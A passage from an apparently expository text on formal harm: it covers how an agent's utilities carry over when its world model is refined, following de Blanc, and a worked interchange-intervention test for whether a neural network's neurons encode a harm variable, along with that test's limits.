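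φ maps the new model to the old one, as an abstraction map τ does. But an abstraction map gives each fine state a single coarse state, and both routes to a coarse state must agree exactly. No such map exists for the corridor, because three steps from the left-hand end take the agent to the right-hand end in the old corridor but leave it one step short in the new one.

Verdicts of but-for harm carry over under three conditions. This method does not guarantee the condition on interventions, since it only makes the mismatch small. It guarantees the condition on contrasts for the agent's own actions, because de Blanc keeps the set of actions fixed. It also guarantees the condition on utility whenever φ gives a single answer, since the new utilities are copies of the old ones.

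Copying the utilities can, however, carry a coarse model's mistake into the new model. In the case of Betty's rescue, if φ sends both "survives with a broken arm" and "survives unhurt" to "survives", the two outcomes get the same utility, and the new model repeats the wrong verdict of no harm. Someone has to be able to assign new utilities when a better model reveals a difference that matters to the person. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

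### Looking for harm inside a network

The limits on what behaviour reveals apply to an observer who sees only the system's decisions and their results. Researchers with access to a neural network can also intervene on its parts and use causal abstraction to test what those parts do. In these tests, the network is the fine model and a short algorithm is the coarse one.

Suppose the algorithm takes the utility a of a proposed action and the utility b of the default, computes the harm H = max(0, b − a), and approves the action if a − 2H is positive. To test whether a certain group of neurons has the role of H, one proceeds as follows:

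1. Run the network on a case where a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. The harm is 0, and the network should approve.
2. Run it on another case, where a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, so that the harm is 0.6, and record the activity of the chosen neurons.
3. Run the first case again, but replace the activity of those neurons with the recorded activity.
4. Compare the result with the algorithm's. With a = 0.8 and H = 0.6, the algorithm gives 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the network should now reject the action.

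Repeating this for many pairs of cases gives the network's interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs in which the network does what the algorithm predicts. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied such a test to harm or any other moral concept, so it is unknown whether existing networks contain a variable of this kind.

A high score would be better evidence than a correlation between the neurons' activity and harm, because a network can carry information that it never uses. But the strength of that evidence depends on the choice of cases. If every harmful case in the test mentioned violence, neurons that respond to violent words could be mistaken for a harm variable. And the test could distinguish but-for harm from harm based on actual causation only if it included cases with a backup cause, like that of the two robbers.

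Even a perfect score would not show that the network's verdicts are right, because the test compares the network only with an algorithm and checks neither against the world. For example, a network that perfectly matched the coarse model of the care home would still miss the harm done by the doctor's order.
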